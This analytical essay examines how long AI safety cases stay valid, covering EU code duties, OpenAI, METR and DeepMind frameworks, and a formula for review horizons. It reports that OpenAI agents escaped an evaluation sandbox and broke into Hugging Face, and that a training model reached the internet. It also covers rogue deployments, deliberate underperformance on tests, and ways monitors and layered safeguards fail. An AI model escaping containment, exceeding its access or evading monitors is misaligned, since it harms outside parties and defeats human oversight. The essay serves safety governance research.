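It isn't clear that anything came of this. The signatories' taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July, and CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) covers its discussions of safety and copyright but doesn't mention forecasting. No pooled forecast seems to have been published.

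Companies may be more candid about when they expect to pass their next tier if their forecasts are pooled anonymously, because these estimates reveal something about their product plans. Pooling would also make outliers stand out. But each company defines its own tiers, and the next tier at one may be much higher than at another, so a pooled forecast would need a common threshold, at least for each type of harm. Anonymity would also prevent outsiders from learning which companies forecast well.

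The AI Office would also have to be careful about what it averaged. Suppose five companies each estimate a 10% chance of passing a common cyber threshold within six months. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one company passes would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. They aren't independent, because the companies share techniques and buy similar chips, so the true probability is somewhere between the 10% average and 41%. A regulator preparing for the first dangerous model needs the probability that at least one company passes, rather than the average.

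The July meeting did cover a related problem, the "marginal-risk" clauses in some company frameworks. Under these clauses, a company may consider pushing capabilities further if a competitor deploys a potentially unsafe system. CADE reports that the AI Office wants companies to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. A company with such a clause can't forecast its future capabilities from its own plans alone, because those plans may change if a competitor deploys such a system.

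### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI (2026) released its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. The document is OpenAI's framework under a Californian law and the public summary of the framework it wrote for the European code. The older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of OpenAI's policy on the most serious risks.

OpenAI's published framework contains no estimate of when its models will reach a new tier. That isn't necessarily a breach. Signatories must show the AI Office the whole document, but they need to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may also remove sensitive commercial information. So OpenAI may well have given the AI Office an estimate that it hasn't published.

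Outsiders could have checked a public estimate within ten weeks of the framework's release. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). "Critical" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, not one of the new tiers, so the comparison would have been inexact, but outsiders could have learned whether OpenAI had expected such capabilities so soon.

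OpenAI promises that its model reports will record the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold, as the code requires. It doesn't give examples, so a reader can't tell whether these conditions would include a faster doubling time or a new scaffold. It also defines the harms it is concerned with (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident) but doesn't state a tolerable probability per year. Buhl and colleagues' sketch included such a rate, and a reviewer needs one to judge how much risk builds up over a longer design horizon.

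OpenAI's nearest equivalent to an upper-bound scenario is its practice of treating a threshold as crossed when it can't rule this out. The wording describes what OpenAI has done in the past, and OpenAI doesn't promise to do the same in future. It followed this practice with Astra in August, when it applied its strictest controls while the evidence was still preliminary.

As a hypothetical example of such a rule, suppose a threshold lies at a task horizon of 40 hours and a model's estimated horizon is 15 hours, with an interval from 6 to 50. OpenAI can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, so it adds the stronger safeguards, although the central estimate is less than half the threshold. The safety margin grows as the measurement becomes less precise, which is desirable when tests run out of hard tasks. But the rule covers only the model's capability on the day of the test. If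 the interval ran from 10 to 35 hours, the model would pass, and a modest improvement in tools could push it past the threshold a month later. OpenAI also hasn't published a probability at which it considers a threshold ruled out.

The code requires an updated report every six months unless an exemption applies, whereas OpenAI commits only to *determining whether* to update. It will consider an update unnecessary if capabilities haven't "materially" changed. This exemption doesn't mention affordances, which matters because they include new tools and software. However, OpenAI does list changes in how its own systems use a model among the events that could prompt an update. It also promises to assess the framework every year, but the public version leaves out the twelve-month look ahead.

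### Intervals in compute and alerts on capability

Companies were setting their own test schedules before the code existed. METR compared three early policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that companies typically tested before deployment, during training and after deployment. An early draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used compute as its unit. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that OpenAI would test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. ("Effective" compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation.)

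At the growth rates given earlier for compute and algorithms, the effective compute behind leading models doubles in a little over three months. Each doubling corresponds to about 4.5 points on Epoch's index. Within a single training run that uses compute at a steady rate, however, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and the last takes up the second half of the run. A four-month run would therefore have two months between its final two tests.

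Anthropic spaced its tests more widely, and *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that this was potentially unsafe. It cites research in which in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It reasons that some other ability might plausibly change the risk within a threefold increase or less. The step from fivefold to threefold is conjecture, but the fivefold figure is itself a reason for closer spacing. A fivefold increase contains at least two tests if they come at every doubling, and may contain only one if they come more than threefold apart.

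Compute is a sensible unit for the early stages of training, when it is the main thing that changes. It works poorly for post-deployment enhancements. Many of these need no further training, so a company that tested only after each doubling of training compute would never have to retest a finished model after adding them.

Anthropic's 2023 policy built a buffer into its scoring, but its later commitments require more of an argument. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels. This is close to a safety case, but the quoted commitment doesn't set a period for which the case must hold. Under the third version of its policy, Anthropic sets out its assessment in Risk Reports. METR complained that the February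 2026 report overlooked a possible acceleration of AI research. If progress does speed up, an argument that assumed a steady pace will stop holding sooner than its readers expect.

Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a response plan, which bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve. The company doesn't need to predict when a model will reach a threshold, but to set one, it does need to forecast how fast capability can rise. An alert gives useful warning only if its threshold is far enough below the dangerous level to allow for capability growth between two tests, plus growth while the council considers the plan and engineers carry it out.

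### When the model changes during the case

All these arrangements assume that the company can finish assessing a model and then rely on the result for a while. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for safety documentation during training does not make that assumption. A model in training changes every day, and the run is meant to make it more capable, so a test result from the start of the run no longer describes the model at the end.

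The proposal followed an incident in July, when OpenAI agents undergoing a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy. It held back its largest planned run for longer while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. Help Net Security quotes OpenAI as wanting "more evidence of alignment" before it went ahead. Using the behavior of a small run to predict that of a large one is a forecast across scale rather than time. Scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, so outsiders have no established curve to check such a forecast against.

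*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), gives the details of the September guidelines. A safety case for a training run should cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave, confines it, and watches for trouble. Another member of the team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any of them can veto the run.

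Several of the guidelines are review triggers. If someone discovers a problem that may invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must immediately start a plan to pause every affected run. Training also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. OpenAI's monitoring rules from August suggest how short that time can be. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. The shortest reaction time for a model in training is about an hour, compared with six months between reviews for an assessed model on the market.

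These triggers reduce the need for a forecast but can't remove it. Containment depends on how capable the model becomes during the run, but Bu's account gives no estimate of this and no calendar period. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company trains frontier models without live internet access and continually has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If those models fail to escape, OpenAI has good evidence that its containment holds against attackers of their strength. But the model in training may become stronger than any of them before the run ends, so the safety case needs an allowance for the difference. A company could estimate this allowance from the capability gaps between earlier models and their successors, then retest the containment with the newest checkpoint whenever the run uses up part of the allowance.

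By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review to move from research to use by employees, and again before release to the public. The design horizon of each case then runs to the end of a stage, however many weeks that takes. This suits the later stages, where the model's weights may stay fixed. Capability grows fastest during research, so a whole stage is a long time to rely on one argument, and the triggers matter most there.

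OpenAI may also want to tie future checks to a measurement. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, describes a plan that would require developers to show adequate safeguards at successive capability thresholds. One proposed measure, to be used alongside other tests, is perplexity. This is *e* raised to the power of a model's average loss, so it carries the same information as the loss in a scaling law. By Hoffmann's formula, ten times as much compute lowers the perplexity of a model like Chinchilla from about 7.0 to 6.4.

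Companies can measure perplexity precisely and predict it well, which makes it attractive for a shared rule. But a rare and dangerous skill may not show up in average loss, so a perplexity threshold could trigger a review but couldn't settle its outcome. The proposal reportedly doesn't specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass it.

### A fixed window

METR has tried assessing companies instead of models. For *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also shared private information on how staff used and monitored AI and on the pace of progress. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically rather than wait for a product launch.

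METR studied rogue deployment, meaning a set of AI agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether the agents had the means to start one, whether they might try, and whether the safeguards would prevent it. It concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments during the period it assessed, but couldn't have made them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them.

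METR limited the finding to those four weeks. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the coming months, and it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Its November 2025 assessment, by contrast, had made a claim about the following six months. The new method is weaker as a safety case because it has no design horizon, but its evidence is better because METR could test unreleased models directly instead of guessing how far ahead they were. An assessor could combine the two methods by measuring internal models during a fixed window and then bounding growth until the next window, which in this case is eight or nine months away.

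The Hugging Face break-in happened four months after the window METR assessed, February and March, so it doesn't contradict METR's verdict. It fits the warning that followed the verdict, and it shows why readers shouldn't assume that a finding about one period still holds later.

The companies kept some control. Any of them could have left silently before approving the use of its private information, and they could redact or anonymise details. METR admits it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. But the companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

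METR's autumn review of automated research at Anthropic had a narrower subject, the pace of progress, and its estimate was close to Anthropic's own. A safety case needs both a test of where a company's models stand, as in the Frontier Risk Report, and a test of the growth rate used to project them forward, as in the Anthropic review. An error in the growth rate matters more over a longer design horizon, so a regulator that allows twelve months has more reason to pay for the second kind of test than one that allows three.

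None of the documents in the table below derives its period from a measured rate of progress.

| Document | Period | Unit | Forecast required | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, model report | Six months for the most capable models, with exemptions; sooner if a trigger occurs | Calendar time and events | Planned development over six months, likely differences in later versions, and conditions for lapse | Risk management must keep up with improving models; none for six months |
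| EU code, framework | Twelve months; sooner if its adequacy is in doubt | Calendar time and events | Date of the next risk tier; expected development and use over twelve months | As above; none for twelve months |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Decision on updating every six months; framework assessment every twelve | Calendar time and events | Foreseeable conditions for lapse; no published date for the next tier | Compliance with European and Californian rules |
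| OpenAI, safety cases during development | Until the next stage, or until a new problem or unanswered alert | Stage of development and events | None described | Stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training |
| METR, Frontier Risk Report | 16 February to 16 March 2026; repeat tentatively planned for late 2026 | Calendar time, for a whole company | None required; METR expected the risk to grow | Rapidly advancing capabilities; none for the length of the window |

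## Calculating how long a safety case can stand

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how long a safety case is valid and why. (That case argued that Google DeepMind's models couldn't scheme, or deceive their overseers in pursuit of hidden aims.) A developer can answer by working out how long it would take for models to become too capable for the argument to hold, but it first has to choose a unit of measurement.

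### Dates, compute, capability and events

A date is the easiest limit to enforce, because a regulator can see that a case has expired without testing anything. The fictional robotics company in Barrett and colleagues' example has a claim window of three months. But AI progress can vary widely over the same period. In six months, a task horizon that doubles every 207 days grows 1.8-fold, while one that doubles every 89 days grows fourfold.

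Added compute is closer to the cause of progress. A company knows how much compute it plans to use for a training run, so it can state in advance that a case holds up to twice the present amount. However, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that capability can rise while training compute stays the same. It cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A horizon stated in training compute would not have accounted for this gain.

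Counting "effective" compute only partly solves this. Researchers usually convert a better algorithm into compute by estimating how much more compute the old algorithm would have needed to reach the same performance. Effective compute is therefore partly a measure of capability, which creates another problem.

METR's report on GPT-5 had that problem. It concluded that further development was unlikely to be dangerous if capability increased by no more than it had from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with no risky changes to the models' architecture or to what they could access. But a forecast should estimate how capable the next models will be, and this one assumed a limit on their capability. If OpenAI had built a dangerous model a month later that exceeded the limit, METR's claim would still have been true because it didn't cover such a model. METR later wrote that forward-looking assessments should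 ideally use inputs such as calendar time or compute to avoid this circularity, and it switched to a period of six months.

The old limit also covered less than six months. When METR assessed GPT-5, it estimated o3's task horizon at about 90 minutes and GPT-5's at 137 minutes, an increase by a factor of about 1.5. An increase of that size takes about four months if the horizon doubles every 207 days, and less than two months if it doubles every 89. The measurement error on either model is much larger than the increase, so METR would have struggled to tell when a new model had improved by that much.

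Capability works better as a threshold for stopping than as a forecast. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 for safety checks at successive thresholds takes this approach. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This isn't circular, because the developer promises to stop at the threshold without claiming to know when it will get there.

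Measuring capability by perplexity, as OpenAI suggests, is difficult. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports, citing TechCrunch, that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its model much more dangerous by letting it reason for longer, and the model's perplexity might not change. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity values, because OpenAI calculated them with internal code.

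The fourth unit is an event. In Barrett and colleagues' example, moving to a new version of the underlying model, such as from Gemini 2.5 to 2.6, suspends the agent's right to merge code until the company has revalidated the case. This requires no estimate of growth, but someone has to choose the right events and notice when they happen. The review of DeepMind's case found this especially important for inability arguments, because they depend on the model lacking some abilities that developers are trying to add. Understanding its own circumstances, for example, makes a model more useful but also better at scheming. The review therefore calls for each case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

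A developer can combine these units by setting a final date and listing the events that would bring it forward. Only the final date needs a calculation.

### An illustrative calculation

The formula below is an illustration, not an established method. It gives the number of days a company can wait before it must start a new assessment:

H = D × log₂(C_max / C₀) − L − R

C₀ is the present capability and C_max is the highest capability the safety argument covers. The logarithm is the number of doublings between them, and D is the number of days each doubling takes. L is how far the company's unreleased models are ahead of the one it tested. R is the time needed to detect a change and respond to it.

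In METR's November 2025 assessment, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a task horizon of 2.7 hours. METR's argument covered models with horizons of up to 20 hours, and METR allowed 60 days for unreleased models. Going from 2.7 to 20 hours is a 7.4-fold increase, or 2.89 doublings. At the slow rate of 207 days per doubling, that takes 598 days, and subtracting the 60 days leaves 538 days.

Two recent cases give a rough idea of R. METR's evaluation took two weeks, and eight days into it OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run the tests again. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability in the model Astra. By 1 September, 25 days later, it considered Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Adding the two weeks of testing to these 25 days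 gives a rough R of 39 days.

| Doubling time | From 2.7 hours, before response time | From 2.7 hours, after 39 days for response | From 5 h 50 min, before response time | From 5 h 50 min, after 39 days for response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 538 | 499 | 308 | 269 |
| 131 days | 318 | 279 | 173 | 134 |
| 89 days | 197 | 158 | 98 | 59 |

The last two columns start from the upper limit of METR's confidence interval for the model. A six-month horizon is about 182 days. From the central estimate, six months looks safe at all three growth rates, but once the developer subtracts the response time, it no longer looks safe at the fastest rate. From the upper limit, it looks safe only at the slowest rate. Six months looked comfortable to METR because it used slower growth rates.

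Combining the upper limit with the 89-day rate is harsh, since the model would have to be much better than it seemed and progress would also have to be fast. But the 131-day rate isn't extreme, and combined with the upper limit, it also gives less than six months.

The 39 days may be optimistic. OpenAI was already strengthening its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in when it tested Astra, so a company starting from nothing would need longer. Even with that head start, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused because their environments didn't yet meet the new security requirements.

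METR argued that models were safe up to the 20-hour ceiling. Nobody has shown that 21 hours is dangerous, so the formula calculates how long METR's argument lasts and can't predict when harm becomes possible. Doubling or halving the ceiling changes every result by one doubling time. The 197 days in the table would become 286 with a ceiling of 40 hours, or 108 if METR had been too generous and the right ceiling was 10 hours. A sudden doubling of capability would also shorten the 197 days by 89.

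A developer can also choose how long the safety case must stand and calculate the capability ceiling it needs. Six months, plus 60 days for unreleased models and 39 for response, comes to 281 days. At the 89-day doubling rate, capability grows ninefold in that time, so the argument would have to cover models with a task horizon of 24 hours, or 52 if the upper limit is correct. The developer would then have to explain why a system that usually completes a software task the length of a working week couldn't do serious harm.

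For one released model with fixed weights, D should measure how quickly people improve the prompts and tools around it, and L drops out. The eightfold yearly improvement in the earlier invented example is a doubling every four months. If the argument could withstand a tenfold gain, it would last just over 13 months at that rate, or 11 months at twelvefold a year, before response time is subtracted. The evidence for D is still the weak point in this calculation.

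The formula gives a single number of days without showing how uncertain it is. Forecast errors also grow with the length of the forecast, so a result of 538 days is much less reliable than one of 59. A developer should run the formula with several defensible input values and choose a horizon that most of the results support.

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's classification of hacking ability provides a check that doesn't use METR's data. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development as well.

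OpenAI had some warning before it reached the first level, High. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* on 10 December 2025 that the company was assuming new models could pose a high risk. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High in hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical about seven months later, on 1 September. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the host computer when someone opened a web page.

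Suppose OpenAI had written a twelve-month safety case in February that assumed none of its models would reach Critical. The case would have failed with about five months left, when OpenAI found that it could no longer rule out Critical. A six-month case would have expired in August, at about the same time, and would have left no time to prepare.

The interval is only one observation, and its endpoints are the dates when OpenAI classified the models. OpenAI treated the February model as High but may not have proved that it was. The tests that changed OpenAI's assessment of Astra took a few days in August, but Astra may have had the ability for some time before anyone tested it. Another developer's levels could also be much further apart.

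The interval still gives some indication of the gap's size. AISI's revised estimate was that cyber task horizons doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, seven months is about one and a half doublings, or a factor of 2.8. Newer models exceeded AISI's trend, so the true factor may be higher. Still, two levels that sound far apart in a policy may be only a few doublings apart, and a developer can't tell how many without measuring both on the same scale.

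### Replacing a long forecast with a trigger

A developer who distrusts a forecast for six months can make one for the next few weeks instead and test more often. It sets a review trigger low enough that capability can't reach the ceiling before the next test and the response to it. If I is the number of days between tests, the highest safe trigger is

C_trigger = C_max / 2^((I + R) / D).

This calculation assumes that the developer tests its unreleased models directly, so it needs no allowance for their lead over released models. With a ceiling of 20 hours, a doubling time of 89 days and 39 days to respond, the developer can set the trigger at 11.7 hours if it tests monthly, but must lower it to 7.3 hours if it tests quarterly. More frequent testing therefore lets the developer rely on the same argument for longer.

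The trigger still depends on a forecast growth rate. If progress became twice as fast just after a test, a model at 11.7 hours could reach 34 hours before the developer had finished responding. With quarterly tests, a model at 7.3 hours could reach 55 hours. Shorter intervals between tests reduce the damage from a wrong forecast.

Incidents can reveal dangers that nobody wrote a test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained to work on long tasks, used by a few employees, failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. This worked because the first failures were mild enough to learn from. A trigger based on incidents depends on such mild first failures, which are a poor assumption for an attack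 on a power grid.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers a more systematic version, in which a developer attaches measurable safety indicators to the individual claims in a case and sets an alert threshold for each indicator. In a hypothetical case claiming that monitors catch 95% of attempts to evade them, a fall to 90% in regular tests could void that claim and everything that depends on it. The developer still has to know which indicators matter. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues' open research questions included when and how to update a case after deployment, and these newer proposals answer only part of that question.

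### When the warning arrives with the danger

Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can count on any warning. A safety buffer works only if a weaker, measurable ability, which they call a precursor, appears before the dangerous one and evaluators notice it in time. They describe two ways this could fail. The gap between the two abilities may be smaller than expected, so that the dangerous one arrives between two tests. Or both may arrive together because they have a common cause. For example, better scaffolding might improve a model's ability to find software flaws and its ability to exploit them at the same time.

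More frequent tests help with the first failure but not the second. However carefully the developer has calculated R, it has no time to respond if the precursor arrives on the same day as the danger. Barnett and Thiergart think thorough tests could still catch a sudden gain before a company releases a model, which would let the company protect the public from misuse. But a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal use, before those tests take place.

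Continuous monitoring is the usual reply, because a monitor looks for dangerous behaviour directly and doesn't need a precursor. OpenAI replayed the activity from the July break-in through its newer system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In a real incident in September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

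IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI now has a central control that halts further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop command. It also reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident. So response time includes both stopping the model, which a company may be able to do within minutes if the model is its own, and making it safe to restart, which may then take days or weeks.

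The replay is weaker evidence than the September incident, because OpenAI had redesigned its monitoring in response to the break-in it replayed. Coverage also matters more than speed. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that OpenAI didn't notice the July intrusion when it happened. At the time, OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest but left out some training and evaluation involving tools. Wider coverage adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

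Monitoring works only if harm takes longer than detection and monitors can still understand what a model is doing. The second condition may become harder to meet over time. InfoCom reports that OpenAI finds monitoring harder as models become more capable, which is why the company wants its first threshold to depend on monitoring. A monitor also can't watch stolen or downloaded copies, so a safety case for releasing weights can't rely on monitoring.

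### Confidence without numbers

A developer could calculate a horizon carefully and still be too confident in the tests it relies on. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer accuse five companies of this overconfidence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published the essay, though the three speak only for themselves.

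They criticize OpenAI's old rule of testing at least whenever effective compute more than doubled. They object that nobody knows whether a 1.5-fold increase could unlock a dangerous ability, so OpenAI couldn't know that it was testing often enough. They also object that Google DeepMind's alert thresholds don't account for the possibility that a test fails to raise the alert. They found that none of the five frameworks gave probabilities for such failures or specified how much risk should remain after safeguards.

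Some of this is out of date, because the documents they reviewed are from December 2023 to March 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced its framework and introduced safety cases. Their complaint about missing probabilities still applies to much of what companies publish.

It also applies to the formula above, which treats every test as certain to detect a dangerous ability. Suppose each test has a one in five chance of missing the ability. If the errors were independent, two tests would both miss it only 4% of the time. But if a test in March misses it because the scaffold is poor or the model underperforms on purpose, a test in June will probably miss it for the same reason. The chance that both tests miss could then be close to 20%, and testing twice as often would barely help. An independent team with different methods might help more.

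Another reply is to make a narrower claim. Barrett and colleagues' fictional company argues only that one version of one system is safe for one job over three months, which is much easier to support than a claim about everything a model might ever do. But the risk outside the claim remains, and someone has to add it up. If a company writes ten narrow cases, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure is nearly 10%. Narrow claims are reassuring only if the company also estimates the total risk, as Collman and colleagues asked.

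### Safeguards for a model that could do harm

Even a company that accepts all this may not have time to write a strong case. An inability argument stops working when a model passes the ceiling, and the arguments that might replace it are less mature. Buhl and colleagues expected that safety cases for future systems would probably need significant research breakthroughs. If models reach the ceiling before the research is ready, the company has to pause, accept a weaker case or go ahead without one. Competition makes a long pause expensive, and the company may be reluctant to pause if it thinks its rivals are more reckless.

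The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI acknowledging that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". Feakins and colleagues discuss a related criticism by Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases can harm developers' reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This reply addresses Greenblatt's worry about paperwork better than the problem of time, because engineers can follow good practice from the first day and still lack a method for showing that a very capable model isn't deceiving them.

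The most common solution is to rely on safeguards that would work even if the model could do harm. OpenAI depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment. After release, it depends more on alignment and system-level controls. Several imperfect safeguards can be enough when combined. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all three fail one time in a thousand.

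The weak assumption here is that the layers fail independently. A model that is good at hacking might use the same skill to escape its sandbox and disable its monitor, in which case the chance of total failure could be nearer one in ten. Individual layers also let some attacks through. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts with the same odds, there would be a 59% chance that at least one would get past the refusals. OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals, including classifiers and account monitoring, and a safety case would need to show that these catch the attempts that get through.

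The formula still applies to safeguards because they also have a limited life. C_max is then the strongest model or attacker that the developer has shown the safeguards can withstand. Each doubling of C_max adds one doubling time to the horizon. At a doubling time of 89 days, the developer would have to double C_max about four times a year just to keep the horizon from shrinking, and each time it would need new evidence that the safeguards hold.
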